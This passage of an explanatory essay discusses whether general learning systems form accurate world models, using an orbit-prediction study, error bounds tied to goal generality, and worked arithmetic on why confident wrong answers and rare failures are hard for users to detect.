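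The new model learned different methods depending on how much of the planet's past path it was given. Given a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Given only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's theory. Both methods predict an undisturbed planet's path well, but continuing an ellipse would fail for a spacecraft that fired its engines.

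A general learner can therefore find the underlying law if its built-in assumptions suit the problem. The assumptions that worked here were simple, such as that nearby points are related and that the recent past is enough to predict what comes next. But Liu and colleagues knew which law to look for. If the law were unknown, it would be harder to tell whether a model had found it or had only continued the curve.

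### Greater generality and visible ignorance

The theorems give some reason to expect that greater generality reduces these errors. An agent that can achieve longer sequences of goals must have a more accurate model. Under the bound of Richens and colleagues, making the sequences four times as long roughly halves the possible error. An agent with more varied goals can also safely ignore fewer distinctions. For example, a system that designs medicines would need to know that death is permanent if it also had to run a hospital.

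Generality can make a system's errors harder to see. A chess engine can't answer a question about how to treat a burn, so nobody relies on it for medical advice. A language model can answer in the same confident prose whether or not it has learned anything about burns.

Greater knowledge doesn't remove this danger. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest and responds "I don't know" to the others. A second model answers only 50 correctly but gives wrong answers to only 10% of the rest. The first gives 20 more right answers but also 13 more wrong ones (18 rather than 5). Someone who can check the answers may prefer the first model, but anyone who can't may be better off with the second, because about 91% of the answers it gives are right, compared with about 80% for the first.

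Rare errors are hard to find by testing. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of passing all of 100 random tests, but it will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. As a system improves, it takes more tests to find what is still missing from its model, and users have less reason to run them.

A general model's gaps would be easier to see if it declined to answer more often when it doesn't know. But it can do this only when something indicates that it doesn't know. The reasoner with two hypotheses about the coin would not decline, because it calculates the odds that it is right as 800,000 to 1.
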